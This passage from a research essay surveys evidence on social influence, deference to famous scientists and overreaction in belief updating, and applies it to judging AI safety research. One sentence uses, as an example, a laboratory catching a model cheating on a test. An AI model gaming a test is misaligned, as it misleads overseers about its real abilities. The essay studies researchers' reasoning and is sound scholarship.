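Individual mistakes may cancel out, so some experimenters have measured the accuracy of whole groups. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let people see each other's estimates of factual quantities and revise their own. The estimates became more alike, but the group as a whole did not get closer to the truth, so anyone who took the growing agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

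Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can help if nobody has too much of it. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network with no central figure, a centralized network or a control condition, and had them estimate quantities such as the calories in food. Social influence made the group's estimate more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones.

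Influence can improve a group's average if people who are nearly right change their answers less than people who are far off. Suppose the true number is 50 and three people guess 45, 80 and 85, an average of 70. The first is sure of her answer and keeps it, while the others each move halfway to the average of the other two guesses. The average falls to about 64. But if the person who guessed 85 is sure and the other two move, the average rises to about 74.

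So the benefit depends on whether more confident people are more accurate. This is often true when people estimate calories, since they have eaten many meals and read many labels. Kahneman and Klein's work gives little reason to expect it among people who have never learned whether their judgements were right, so in a long-horizon field the most confident member may be no more accurate than the others.

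In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralization the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq (2020) reanalyzes four experiments with 4,002 people and concludes that network structure alone is not enough to predict whether influence will help. For example, a central figure who happens to be right can improve the group's estimate.

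### When groups cannot see who is right

In these experiments, somebody other than the participants decided who listened to whom. Researchers mostly choose for themselves, and the argument about long-horizon fields implies that they choose badly when they lack feedback. *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) tested that implication directly, so it is the most relevant of the group experiments.

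In the experiment that varied feedback, 702 people looked at scatter plots and estimated how strongly two quantities were correlated. They worked in groups of twelve for 20 rounds. Some members got clear plots and others got poor ones, with few points or misleading outliers, but nobody knew who had which. After round 10, the experimenters reshuffled who got clear plots and who got poor ones. In each round, people guessed alone, saw the guesses of up to three others whom they had chosen to follow, and revised. Some groups then got no feedback, while in others each person saw her own score, and in a third set everyone saw everyone's scores.

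When people could see everyone's scores, they followed the members who were doing well. The correlation between a member's popularity and performance was 0.62, compared with 0.3 when people saw only their own score and 0.2 when they saw none. Performance accounted for about 38% of the variation in popularity with full feedback and 4% without any. People without feedback did slightly better than chance at choosing whom to follow, probably by checking who agreed with them when they felt sure, as in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment.

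Feedback affected accuracy most in the second half of each ten-round block, when people had had time to change whom they followed. In those rounds, groups whose members saw only their own scores had 29% less error than groups without feedback. Groups whose members saw everyone's scores had 29% less error than that, or about half the error of groups without feedback. Seeing only their own scores helped people even though it hardly improved their choice of whom to follow, apparently because they learned when to trust themselves.

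These results support part of the argument. Without feedback, popularity is a poor indicator of who is right, so a community that defers to its most popular members is deferring to people chosen for other reasons. But Almaatouq and colleagues report that groups in contact beat equally large groups of isolated people in all conditions, including those without feedback. In their simulations, as information about others' performance became noisier, the benefit of choosing whom to follow gradually disappeared, until the groups were only as accurate as a simple average of independent guesses. Without feedback, these groups missed an improvement they could have had, which is a milder result than the fourth premise predicts.

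### How far strangers can stand in for colleagues

Almost everyone in these experiments was dealing with computers or with strangers whose opinion of them did not matter, and relationships can change how people use information. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar urn task with married couples. Wives gave their husbands' draws as much weight as their own, while husbands responded less than half as much to their wives' draws as to their own. With strangers, both men and women heavily discounted the other person's draws. If marriage can remove this discount for wives, years of admiring a supervisor's work may well remove it for a doctoral student. The experiments also leave out the pressure to agree with people who control jobs and grants.

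Other differences lead researchers to give others' views less weight. *Receiving other people's advice* reports that people who knew more about a subject discounted advice more, and researchers know a lot about theirs. Hanson points out that copying others makes a person look unsure of her own analysis, which gives anyone who wants to seem capable a reason to disagree. AI experts and skilled forecasters also barely changed each other's views in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks.

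Experimenters need tasks with known answers to tell whether people give advice the wrong weight. This probably makes it easier for subjects to avoid mistakes about shared sources. Enke and Zimmermann's subjects had a diagram of who had copied whom, and about half still made such mistakes. A researcher who hears the same opinion from six colleagues has no diagram, and the colleagues may not remember where they got the opinion. The experiments therefore probably understate how often researchers count one source several times, but they might either understate or overstate how much researchers defer to any one person.

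Crowding out also includes evidence that people never gather, which these experiments could hardly detect. Participants received private evidence with almost no effort, and the experiments measured how much they used it. In a research field, evidence can take years to collect, and an engineer who never runs the test can't give her own result too much weight.

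## How far eminent researchers sway a field

The strangers in those experiments had no reputation, but some people in a research field are famous, and the fourth premise is that the group overreacts to them in particular. Famous researchers get more citations, money and imitators than others. But many of them are famous because their work is good, and good work should get more attention whoever does it. Measuring the effect of fame alone requires changing the researcher's name while keeping the work the same.

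In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton retold a story about Lord Rayleigh, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904. Rayleigh's name was accidentally left off one of his manuscripts, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they found that it had merit after all. Merton thought that eminent scientists generally get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little, and he called this the *Matthew effect*.

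### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) recreated Rayleigh's accident as an experiment. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations, had written a finance paper with Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000. They worked at the same institute, so reviewers could not favour one of them for his affiliation. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The paper had not appeared anywhere, so nobody could look up who wrote it.

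The cleanest comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations gave no name, because the name could not have affected who agreed to review:

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The journal had been publishing 93% of the papers for which it requested revisions, so a difference of this size could easily determine whether a paper was published.

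Normative influence probably explains little of Smith's effect on the reviewers. They were anonymous, so they could not win his favour, and probably few of them knew him. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person makes people judge everything else about that person more favourably.

Some of the difference could still be reasonable, because a reviewer can't check every step of a paper and an author's record is a fair reason to trust the rest. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for its organisation and for its figures and tables, which they could judge for themselves. This is the experiment's best evidence that they gave the name too much weight, although some reviewers may have chosen these marks to match their overall verdict.

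In ordinary review, the author's name also affects who agrees to read the paper. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who replied accepted, compared with 31% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it more gently than those who saw his name only later. The remaining penalty for being unknown was small enough to be due to chance, but the laureate's advantage stayed large.

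This evidence comes from one paper and one laureate. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers far more papers, 21,535 from 71 leading computer science conferences, but is less able to separate the effect of authors' names from that of a paper's quality. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names, even after adjusting for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences that hide names may also differ in other ways that help newcomers.

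### Popularity without a famous name

Readers can always learn something about an author's past work from a famous name. Experimenters can separate influence from quality more clearly by manipulating popularity instead, because they can let the same items compete several times or assign popularity at random.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard. Some people chose without knowing what others had downloaded, while the rest could see earlier choices within their own group. Each group started with the same songs and no downloads, so if quality alone decided success, the same songs should have won in every group. Instead, stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly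 and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

In a later experiment with 12,207 people, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed participants the songs' popularity rankings in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. If research works the same way, chance and early attention might decide which of several decent ideas a field pursues, but would seldom make a terrible one succeed.

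Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the design to research papers, with 1,000 AI agents as the readers. Each agent received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, without the authors' names, and chose which ones to read in full. The agents chose one after another in ten communities of 100. In five of the communities, they could see how many earlier agents had picked each paper.

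Agents who saw earlier choices picked 14.3 papers on average, compared with 17.3 for agents who didn't. Their five communities together picked 73 of the 114 papers, while the independent communities picked 90. The ranking of the papers was still almost identical in the two conditions. Social information mostly concentrated attention on papers that the agents already liked, so 80% of a community's choices went to about 13 papers instead of 23.

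In a second experiment, Chupilkin took twenty papers of middling appeal and showed agents a random half of them as already having five selections. Agents picked papers with this head start 60.00% of the time, and the same papers 14.45% of the time when they started from zero. Differences in quality can't explain the gap, because each paper had the head start in ten communities and started from zero in ten others. The gap also includes any choices that papers with the head start took away from the others.

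The effect is large, but it is weak evidence about people. All the agents were runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same instructions and no memory of earlier choices, so if that model happens to respond strongly to a displayed count, every agent does. In a human field, some people would ignore the count and others would avoid a crowded topic. The effect on human readers could therefore fall well outside the narrow margin of error (41 to 50 percentage points for the head start), which describes only how consistently one model behaves. The agents also never had to spend time on the papers they picked. Their choices correlated only modestly with the papers' citations (0.29 without social information) and hardly at all with downloads, which suggests that they don't choose as economists do.

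### Names that clerks left out

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, announced every new proposal in an email that listed its authors. Between 2000 and 2003, when the clerks were busy, usually just before a meeting, they replaced some of the names with "et al". This created something close to an experiment on engineers. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) examined what happened to those proposals, and they call their study a large-scale replication of the Rayleigh story.

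Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job similar to editing a journal. Proposals from busy periods, when clerks left out names, might have done worse anyway because their authors had rushed them or readers had no time. To correct for this, the researchers measured how much a proposal's chances fell when the clerks left out a chair's name, then subtracted the fall when they left out only ordinary authors' names.

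Among 3,719 unsolicited proposals, about 5.5% of those with no chair among the authors and all names listed in the email were eventually published. Proposals with a chair's name in the email were about 10 percentage points more likely to be published, but this advantage shrank by 6.6 points when the chair's name was left out. By this estimate, two-thirds of the advantage of having a chair as an author came from the name in the email, even though anyone could see all the names by opening the proposal. In the version they published in 2011, Simcoe and Waguespack put the share at up to three-quarters. The exact figure is uncertain because the clerks left out a chair's name on only 127 proposals.

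Readers seem to have used the names to decide what to look at. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, or more than 1,800 pages in total. Proposals by chairs came up on more of its mailing lists when the chair's name was visible. Hiding names made no difference to proposals that working groups had in effect commissioned, which people were going to read anyway. Attention drawn by a name can also make a proposal better, because the engineer can use the comments to improve it.

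The names may have signaled the authors' publication records more than their rank. When Simcoe and Waguespack considered both the chair's position and how many standards documents the hidden authors had published, only hiding the publication record had a clear effect. But the two are closely correlated, so the data can't separate them well.

In Huber and colleagues' experiment, a famous author's name influenced even reviewers who had agreed to read the whole paper. This may be because a journal reviewer judges a paper alone, whereas an IETF proposal goes through months of public criticism. If so, fame should have the most influence on decisions that people make quickly or alone, such as which of forty grant applications to consider further.

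### What happens after a star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole research areas, whereas the studies of names follow single papers. It examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. On average, they had 138 publications and about $16.6 million in grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An algorithm that compares papers' topics, without using citations or collaborations, identified 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Publication rates in the two sets had followed the same path until the deaths.

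After a star researcher died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Both counts exclude the star's own papers. After five years, the increase from non-collaborators had offset the decline among collaborators.

Most of the new papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere. The increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

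Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were put off by the prospect of challenging someone so prominent. In support of this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4%, which could be chance, after the deaths of the rest. Control of money and journals is an unlikely explanation, because in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH panel that judges grant applications, and only three had edited journals.

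The star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. In the subfields of the more highly cited stars, outsiders moved in more readily where work had been less focused on one set of ideas and where few of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels. These comparisons are only suggestive, because subfields with well-connected collaborators differ in other ways too.

When a star scientist dies, the subfield also loses a skilled competitor who might have solved its problems first. Outsiders may have stayed away because they expected to lose that race, even if they thought the star was wrong. The study is therefore strong evidence that eminent researchers affect who works on what, but much weaker evidence that they affect what others believe.

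The study also doesn't show that the subfields would have been better off without their stars. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in an earlier version that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the 2019 version they call the effect on welfare ambiguous, although the subfields that gained most were those that had been losing momentum before the star died. They add that keeping outsiders away might help a field in its early years by letting people build on shared assumptions. That possibility matters for a field as young as AI safety, whose leading figures are mostly still at work.

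Histories of famous scientists are the least useful evidence for telling the effects of fame from the effects of quality. Young and Weimer (2021), in *The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary on the Growth of the Field*, argue that Freud, Darwin, the statistician Ronald Fisher and the linguist Noam Chomsky each held back the field they had transformed. They describe a secret committee of Freud's disciples who promised not to depart publicly from basic ideas such as repression without first consulting the other members, an unusually explicit case of normative influence. But nobody can test whether psychoanalysis would have progressed faster without the committee, and cases chosen because a great figure seems to have slowed a field can't show how often great figures do so.

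### The case for following proven people

An engineer with 1,800 pages to read each week has to skip most of them. If authors who did good work before usually do good work again, she will save time and find more good ideas by reading their work first than by picking at random. She will miss some good proposals by unknown people, but she would miss some under any rule. Following eminent researchers also gets many people working on the same problem, which some problems require.

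Academia gives most of the credit to whoever is first, a habit philosophers call the *priority rule*. This limits crowding because, as Banerjee noted, it makes programmes with fewer rivals more attractive. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, restates his earlier argument that the rule spreads scientists across research programmes in close to the best way for society. He then asks how it can fail and produce *herding*, which he defines as a programme having far more researchers than the optimum. By this definition, a large crowd behind a famous scientist is not herding if the programme deserves that many researchers.

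Competition for credit limits how many researchers follow a leading figure's endorsement. Suppose a hundred researchers choose between two equally promising programmes, and four times as many people double a programme's chance of success. An even split gives the highest expected number of successes. Then a leading figure endorses the first programme, and everyone comes to believe that it is three times as promising as the second. Researchers move to the first programme until it has 90 people and the second has ten, because at that point they expect the same chance of credit in either. The expected number of successes is then about 11% lower than with an even split. It would have been 29% lower if all hundred had joined the first programme.

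Competition for credit can reduce the damage from an exaggerated reputation without removing it. Strevens likewise argues that a "braking effect" may dampen a bias towards one kind of programme, but that more scientists still join such a programme than its merits warrant.

The protection that the priority rule offers also depends on people recognising who was right while the credit can still help a career. It should therefore be weaker in fields where ideas take a long time to test than in chemistry.

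### When influence is excessive

A large effect of fame is compatible with either side of this argument. Even a very high influence weight is not excessive if the leader's judgement has been correspondingly better than other people's. To show that her influence is excessive, researchers need to compare it with how well her ideas, or the ideas she favours, turn out.

Simcoe and Waguespack checked whether the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had favored its chairs' proposals, using a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed for discrimination. If the IETF had let chairs' proposals through too easily, the published ones should have been worse than other people's. They measured quality by later citations. Chairs' work received more citations than other people's from other IETF documents, but there was no clear difference in citations from patents, and the results for academic articles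 were inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the engineers had used names as a reasonable guide to quality.

The test can miss favouritism because it compares the average quality of published proposals, while the standard reviewers applied shows in the weakest ones they accepted. Suppose reviewers publish chairs' proposals of quality 10, 8 and 4. From other people, they publish proposals of quality 7 and 6 but reject one of quality 5. The chairs' published proposals have a higher average, 7.3 against 6.5, even though reviewers held chairs to a lower standard.

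A better test would compare papers that received the same score. Reviewers who see authors' names could score a few hundred papers before other laboratories try to replicate the main results. If famous authors' papers then replicate less often than unknown authors' papers with the same score, the reviewers gave fame too much weight, and if they replicate more often, too little.

Citations are a poor substitute for replications. Chairs' documents had a clear advantage in citations from IETF members, who knew the chairs, but no clear advantage in citations from patents, whose authors mostly had less to do with the chairs. The insiders may have better understood which work was important, or they may have cited the chairs because of their position. Until its results arrive, a long-horizon field must judge work mostly by insiders' citations, so a famous member's influence can produce citations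 that then seem to justify that influence.

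## How to tell overreaction from reasonable updating

If a field's results take decades to arrive, so do the replications that would show whether it gave its famous members too much weight. In the meantime, researchers can record how the field's members change their minds and study those changes. Rational beliefs follow certain rules whatever the answer turns out to be, so researchers can detect violations long before anyone knows who was right.

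### The rational standard

*Bayes' rule* gives the size of a rational change of mind:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the news is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the engineer who heard that the leading figure had adopted the rival design, the ratio was two, which raised her probability for the claim from 20% to 33%. In most research nobody knows the ratio, and careful people can disagree about it.

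But the rule also implies that a rational person never expects her own belief to move in a particular direction, and an observer can use this without knowing the ratio. Suppose the engineer starts with a 20% belief that the design is better, and the leading figure has a 60% chance of adopting it if it is better and a 30% chance if it is not. She should then give adoption a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 36%. Her belief rises to 33% if he adopts the design and falls to 12.5% if he doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the two average 20%, her starting belief.

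Another engineer starts at 20%, jumps to 60% on the good news, and drops to 5% otherwise. Her updated beliefs average about 25%. Somebody who watched many engineers like her could predict that their beliefs would rise on average, which wouldn't be possible if the engineers were using their evidence properly.

### Movement without learning

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test on this idea. They measure a belief's *movement* as the sum of its squared changes. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the probability *p* is 50% and zero when the person is sure. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The rational engineer's expected movement and expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.01. The belief of the engineer who ends up at 60% or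 5% moves more than the fall in her uncertainty justifies, with an expected movement of 0.072 and an expected fall of only 0.043.

The proof needs one line of algebra. If a belief goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The forecaster knows the first factor before the news arrives. If she is rational, the second factor averages zero, so the product also averages zero, whatever kind of evidence she gets. A positive average means her beliefs tend to move back towards 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty.

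Suppose a researcher gives a safety method a 30% chance of working on the next generation of models, then changes her estimate three times:

| Change | Movement | Fall in *p*(1 − *p*) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.0900 | −0.0300 | 0.1200 |
| 0.60 to 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.0225 | −0.0225 | 0.0450 |
| Whole path | 0.1750 | −0.0400 | 0.2150 |

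Her beliefs have moved a good deal, and her uncertainty has risen by 0.04 since she began. This does not prove that she overreacted, because a rational researcher who got one encouraging result, then a discouraging one, then another encouraging one could have followed the same path. Her movement so far is also below 0.21, the amount a rational person who starts at 30% should expect by the time they learn the answer.

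A single belief path is evidence of overreaction only if it is extremely jumpy. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, measured as the sum of squared changes in belief. Reaching that total would take, for example, 23 swings of 30 percentage points each. A single smooth path can never show underreaction, because some kinds of evidence arrive in tiny steps. An engineer who grows slightly more confident with each month that passes without a leak might move very little and still be rational.

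So the test needs many paths, and it compares their average excess with zero. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 17 paths like the researcher's. They also simulated people who gave each piece of evidence 20% too much weight in log odds. The test detected this overreaction 10% of the time with beliefs about ten questions, and 62% of the time with a hundred. A hundred researchers answering the same question don't count as a hundred independent paths, because they mostly react to the same news.

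### What the test has found and what can fool it

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too, so the excess was partly a personal trait. The test also showed that a baseball website's estimates of each team's chance of winning moved about 7% too little, and Augenblick and Rabin could detect this without knowing how the site's algorithm worked.

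A long-horizon field can use this test because it doesn't require known outcomes. The equality between movement and learning holds between any two dates, even if both are long before the answer is known. When Augenblick and Rabin left out the final outcomes of the geopolitical events, the forecasters' excess movement was 32%. The same test could in principle be applied to researchers' beliefs about whether a safety method will hold for systems much more capable than people.

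But passing the test doesn't prove that someone is updating reasonably. Someone who ignores all evidence passes because she never changes her beliefs and never learns anything. Changes that start from exactly 50% also always contribute zero to the result, however large they are.

Some rational people can also fail the test. Suppose AI progresses faster than anyone expected, and ten forecasts about it all rise from 20% to 40%. Each has an excess of 0.12, but all ten may have risen because of the same surprise. An analyst who treated them as independent would report strong evidence of overreaction. Including questions that depend on different things would help, but this is hard because so much in the field depends on how fast AI improves.

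Careless reporting can also make beliefs seem to move more than they do. If a researcher's answers scatter around her real belief with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each step gains an extra 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 of expected movement. On a question where little happens between surveys, her real belief might move five points, which adds only 0.0025. Her recorded movement would then be three times her real movement. Augenblick and Rabin think noise this simple can't explain their forecasters' excess movement, because the errors would have to be implausibly large. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs of language models, treats noise as a more serious problem because it can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Surveys of researchers could estimate the noise by asking some questions twice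 on the same day, although people may remember their first answer.

Overreaction is also simpler to test for when people give the probability that something happens by a fixed date. Many people instead state their views about AI as an expected year of arrival, and a series of expected years can't be tested by itself. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person with the right beliefs about unlikely extremes. The analyst also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. If she expected an event in 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years, the squares of her changes should add up to about 100 by the time it happens, so four changes of five years each would be ordinary. With a standard deviation of three years, they should add up to about nine, and the same four changes would look excessive.

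Finally, the test combines reactions to all news, while the fourth premise is about reactions to influential colleagues. To isolate those reactions, the analyst has to pick weeks by something everyone knew beforehand, such as the date of a leader's annual lecture, and keep them even if the lecture contained nothing notable. Keeping only the weeks in which a leading figure endorsed something would spoil the comparison, because people who hear an endorsement *should* move in its direction on average. It would be useful to compare the lecture weeks with weeks that had a scheduled release of test results.

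### Errors that follow revisions

When outcomes do arrive, an analyst can check whether forecasters tend to overshoot. In 2015 the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced a method that relates each *revision*, the new forecast minus the old one, to the later *error*, the outcome minus the new forecast:

error = *a* + *b* × revision.

If *b* is zero, revisions don't predict errors, as expected of rational forecasters. If *b* is negative, outcomes tend to fall short of raised forecasts, which means forecasters raised them too far. If *b* is positive, forecasters didn't raise them far enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that *b* was about 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation, so when that forecast rose by one percentage point, it should typically have risen by about 1.2 points more.

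In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues applied the method to both average and individual forecasts. They used two surveys of professional forecasters, with about 40 participants at a time, and 22 series of forecasts for variables such as economic growth, unemployment and interest rates. The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, clearly in nine. Individual forecasters overreacted in 14 series, clearly in eight, but underreacted to news about short-term interest rates and unemployment.

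An average forecast can easily underreact even when most of the forecasters overreact, if they have different information. For example, suppose forecasters start out expecting no change in a model's score on a safety test, and each hears a different rumour about the next score. The rumours are so unreliable that a rational forecaster should move 30% of the way to the number she hears, but these forecasters move 45%.

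One forecaster hears that the score will rise by 20 points and predicts a rise of 9. After rumours like that, scores rise by only 6 points on average, so she has overreacted. If the score rises by 10 points and the rumours' errors cancel out, the rumours average 10 but the forecasts average 4.5, which is much too low. Together the rumours are excellent evidence, but each forecaster has heard only one. In this example *b* is −0.33 for individuals and 1.22 for the average.

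If all the forecasters had heard the same rumour of 20 points, no errors would have cancelled. The average forecast would have been 9, and the group would have overreacted exactly as much as its members. A varied group partly hides individual overreaction, but a common source can make the whole group overreact. This is close to the fourth premise, about influential researchers. A field's average view can also move slowly even when its members overreact, so how one behaves doesn't prove how the other does.

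Errors in the data can also distort this test. If a forecaster accidentally types a number that is too high, her revision rises and her error falls, which pushes *b* below zero. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the revision of a forecast for one date with the error of a forecast for another, and still found overreaction.

The greater obstacle for a long-horizon field is that errors can't be measured until outcomes are known. AI safety researchers could take this test on next year's evaluation results but not on the questions that worry them most. An analyst could instead check whether people tend to reverse their revisions later, since a rational person's next change is unpredictable. But in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with a hundred questions, a test for such reversals detected the mild overreaction only 14% of the time, compared with 62% for a test of excess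 movement. And if the same leader keeps influencing everyone, people may never reverse their revisions.

### The same argument under two names

Neither test shows why somebody overreacted. To isolate the effect of a person's standing, an experimenter has to vary the name and keep the argument the same, as Huber and colleagues did with a Nobel laureate's paper. A similar study of AI safety researchers could measure changes in belief instead of recommendations to a journal.

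The experimenter would first ask pairs of co-authors, one famous and one little known, for short arguments they had written together and shown to nobody else. The experimenter could then show an argument under either author's name, which would be true though incomplete, and explain this to readers afterwards. Some arguments would be about experiments that somebody had already run but not published, and the others about unanswered questions, such as whether a method will still work when models can do research better than people.

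Each participant would give a probability for the claim, read the argument under a famous name, an unknown name or no name, and then give a new probability. Which of the three she saw would be random for each argument.

The natural outcome measure is the factor by which a reader's odds change. Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, and so does going from 50% to 80%. If readers multiply their odds by four when they see the famous name and by two when they see the unknown one, the famous name contributes an extra factor of two. The experimenter would average the logarithms of these factors, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.

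A factor of two might be reasonable if the famous authors are better judges. The experimenter could test this by asking all the authors to predict the results of a separate set of finished experiments, half of which succeeded. Suppose the famous authors are right 70% of the time and the unknown ones 60%. A prediction without an argument should then multiply a reader's odds by 70/30, or 2.3, if it comes from a famous author, and by 60/40, or 1.5, if it comes from an unknown one. The famous name therefore justifies an extra factor of about 1.6, so readers who gave it two overreacted. They probably overreacted by more than this comparison suggests, because they had also read the argument, which already conveys some of what makes a good judge's opinion valuable and should make the name count for less.

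This control works only for claims that somebody can check. For the distant questions, the experimenter would have to assume that an author who is good at predicting finished experiments is equally good at predicting the behaviour of systems nobody has built. Readers might think that the famous authors' main advantage is on those distant questions, and no result could prove these readers wrong.

There are also practical difficulties. Because the field is small, well-read participants may recognise an argument's style whatever name is on it. Keeping them would understate the name's influence, but leaving them out would remove the people who know the field best. Readers would also be suspicious of an argument that contradicted its famous author's known views.

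The study would need many readers. If the logarithms of these factors have a standard deviation of one, detecting a name that multiplies the factor by 1.25 would take about 320 readings under each of the two names. Several readings by the same person count for less than readings by different people. A small effect wouldn't rule out overreaction in the field, because participants would answer privately, with no reason to please anyone, and would see each argument only once. At work, they might hear the same argument from six colleagues.

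### Overreaction to weak evidence

People can also overreact when nobody else is involved. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports an experiment in which 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and were asked which deck it came from. Earlier experiments of this type had mostly found that people react too little. But in the earlier experiments that used a single card or its equivalent, the card always pointed to the right deck at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues also tried much weaker evidence, and found that people reacted too much to it.

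The average answers fitted a simple formula. If *S* is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, people treated it as having a strength of about 0.88 × *S*^0.76. Starting from even odds, this gives:

| Rational belief after seeing the card | Belief according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

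Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to people's uncertainty about how strong a piece of evidence is. Someone who knows that the news is good, but not how good, will treat it as moderately good, and so will overreact if it is weak and underreact if it is strong. Participants with less experience of the task made larger errors, which fits this explanation.

The same pattern appeared outside the card game. Basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. In betting markets and in options on the US stock market, prices moved too much when the outcome was far in the future and too little when it was near.

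A single error of one percentage point hardly matters, but many of them can. Suppose a researcher hears twenty pieces of news, one at a time, each of which should move her from 50% to 51% on its own. If all twenty point the same way, she should end up at 69%, but if she reacts to each as the formula predicts, she ends up at 82%.

This suggests that scarce feedback could cause overreaction even without social influence. Without decisive results, people have to rely on weak evidence, such as a small test, an anecdote or a change in somebody's tone, and they have few chances to learn how much each kind is worth. A researcher who worked alone on a distant question might therefore change her mind too often, and hiding the names of famous researchers from her would not help.

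There are good reasons to doubt that it works this way in every field, or for every kind of question:

- **Direction.** The theory assumes that people know which way the news points. When a laboratory catches a model cheating on a test, one researcher may see a sign that models cheat and another a sign that tests catch them. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to react too little.
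- **Adding up.** Augenblick and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that people gave less weight to several cards shown together than to one card. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, likewise found that people don't realise how strongly two weak signs of a rare event support it together. If an event has a 1% chance and each sign is ten times as likely when it is coming, one sign raises the chance to 9% and two raise it to 50%.
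- **Type of question.** Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. They reacted too little when they judged which hidden state they were in, and too much when they forecast what would happen next. Researchers might likewise be too slow to decide that a method is unsound and too quick to change their forecasts of next year's results.
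- **Several features at once.** Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who neglect several features of a problem can overreact to weak and strong evidence alike, and their experiments support this.

Excess movement in AI safety researchers' beliefs would therefore not show that they defer too much. To separate deference from overreaction to weak evidence, an experimenter could give some participants a prediction from a respected colleague and others the same prediction from a computer program. Both groups would be told that their source has been right 60% of the time on similar questions, so the two predictions would be equally strong evidence. If people moved too far in both cases, they would be overreacting to weak evidence. If they moved further for the colleague, the difference would be due to the person. They might also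 move less for the colleague, since the people in Chennai gave evidence less weight when somebody else had found it.

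## Deference in forecasts about AI

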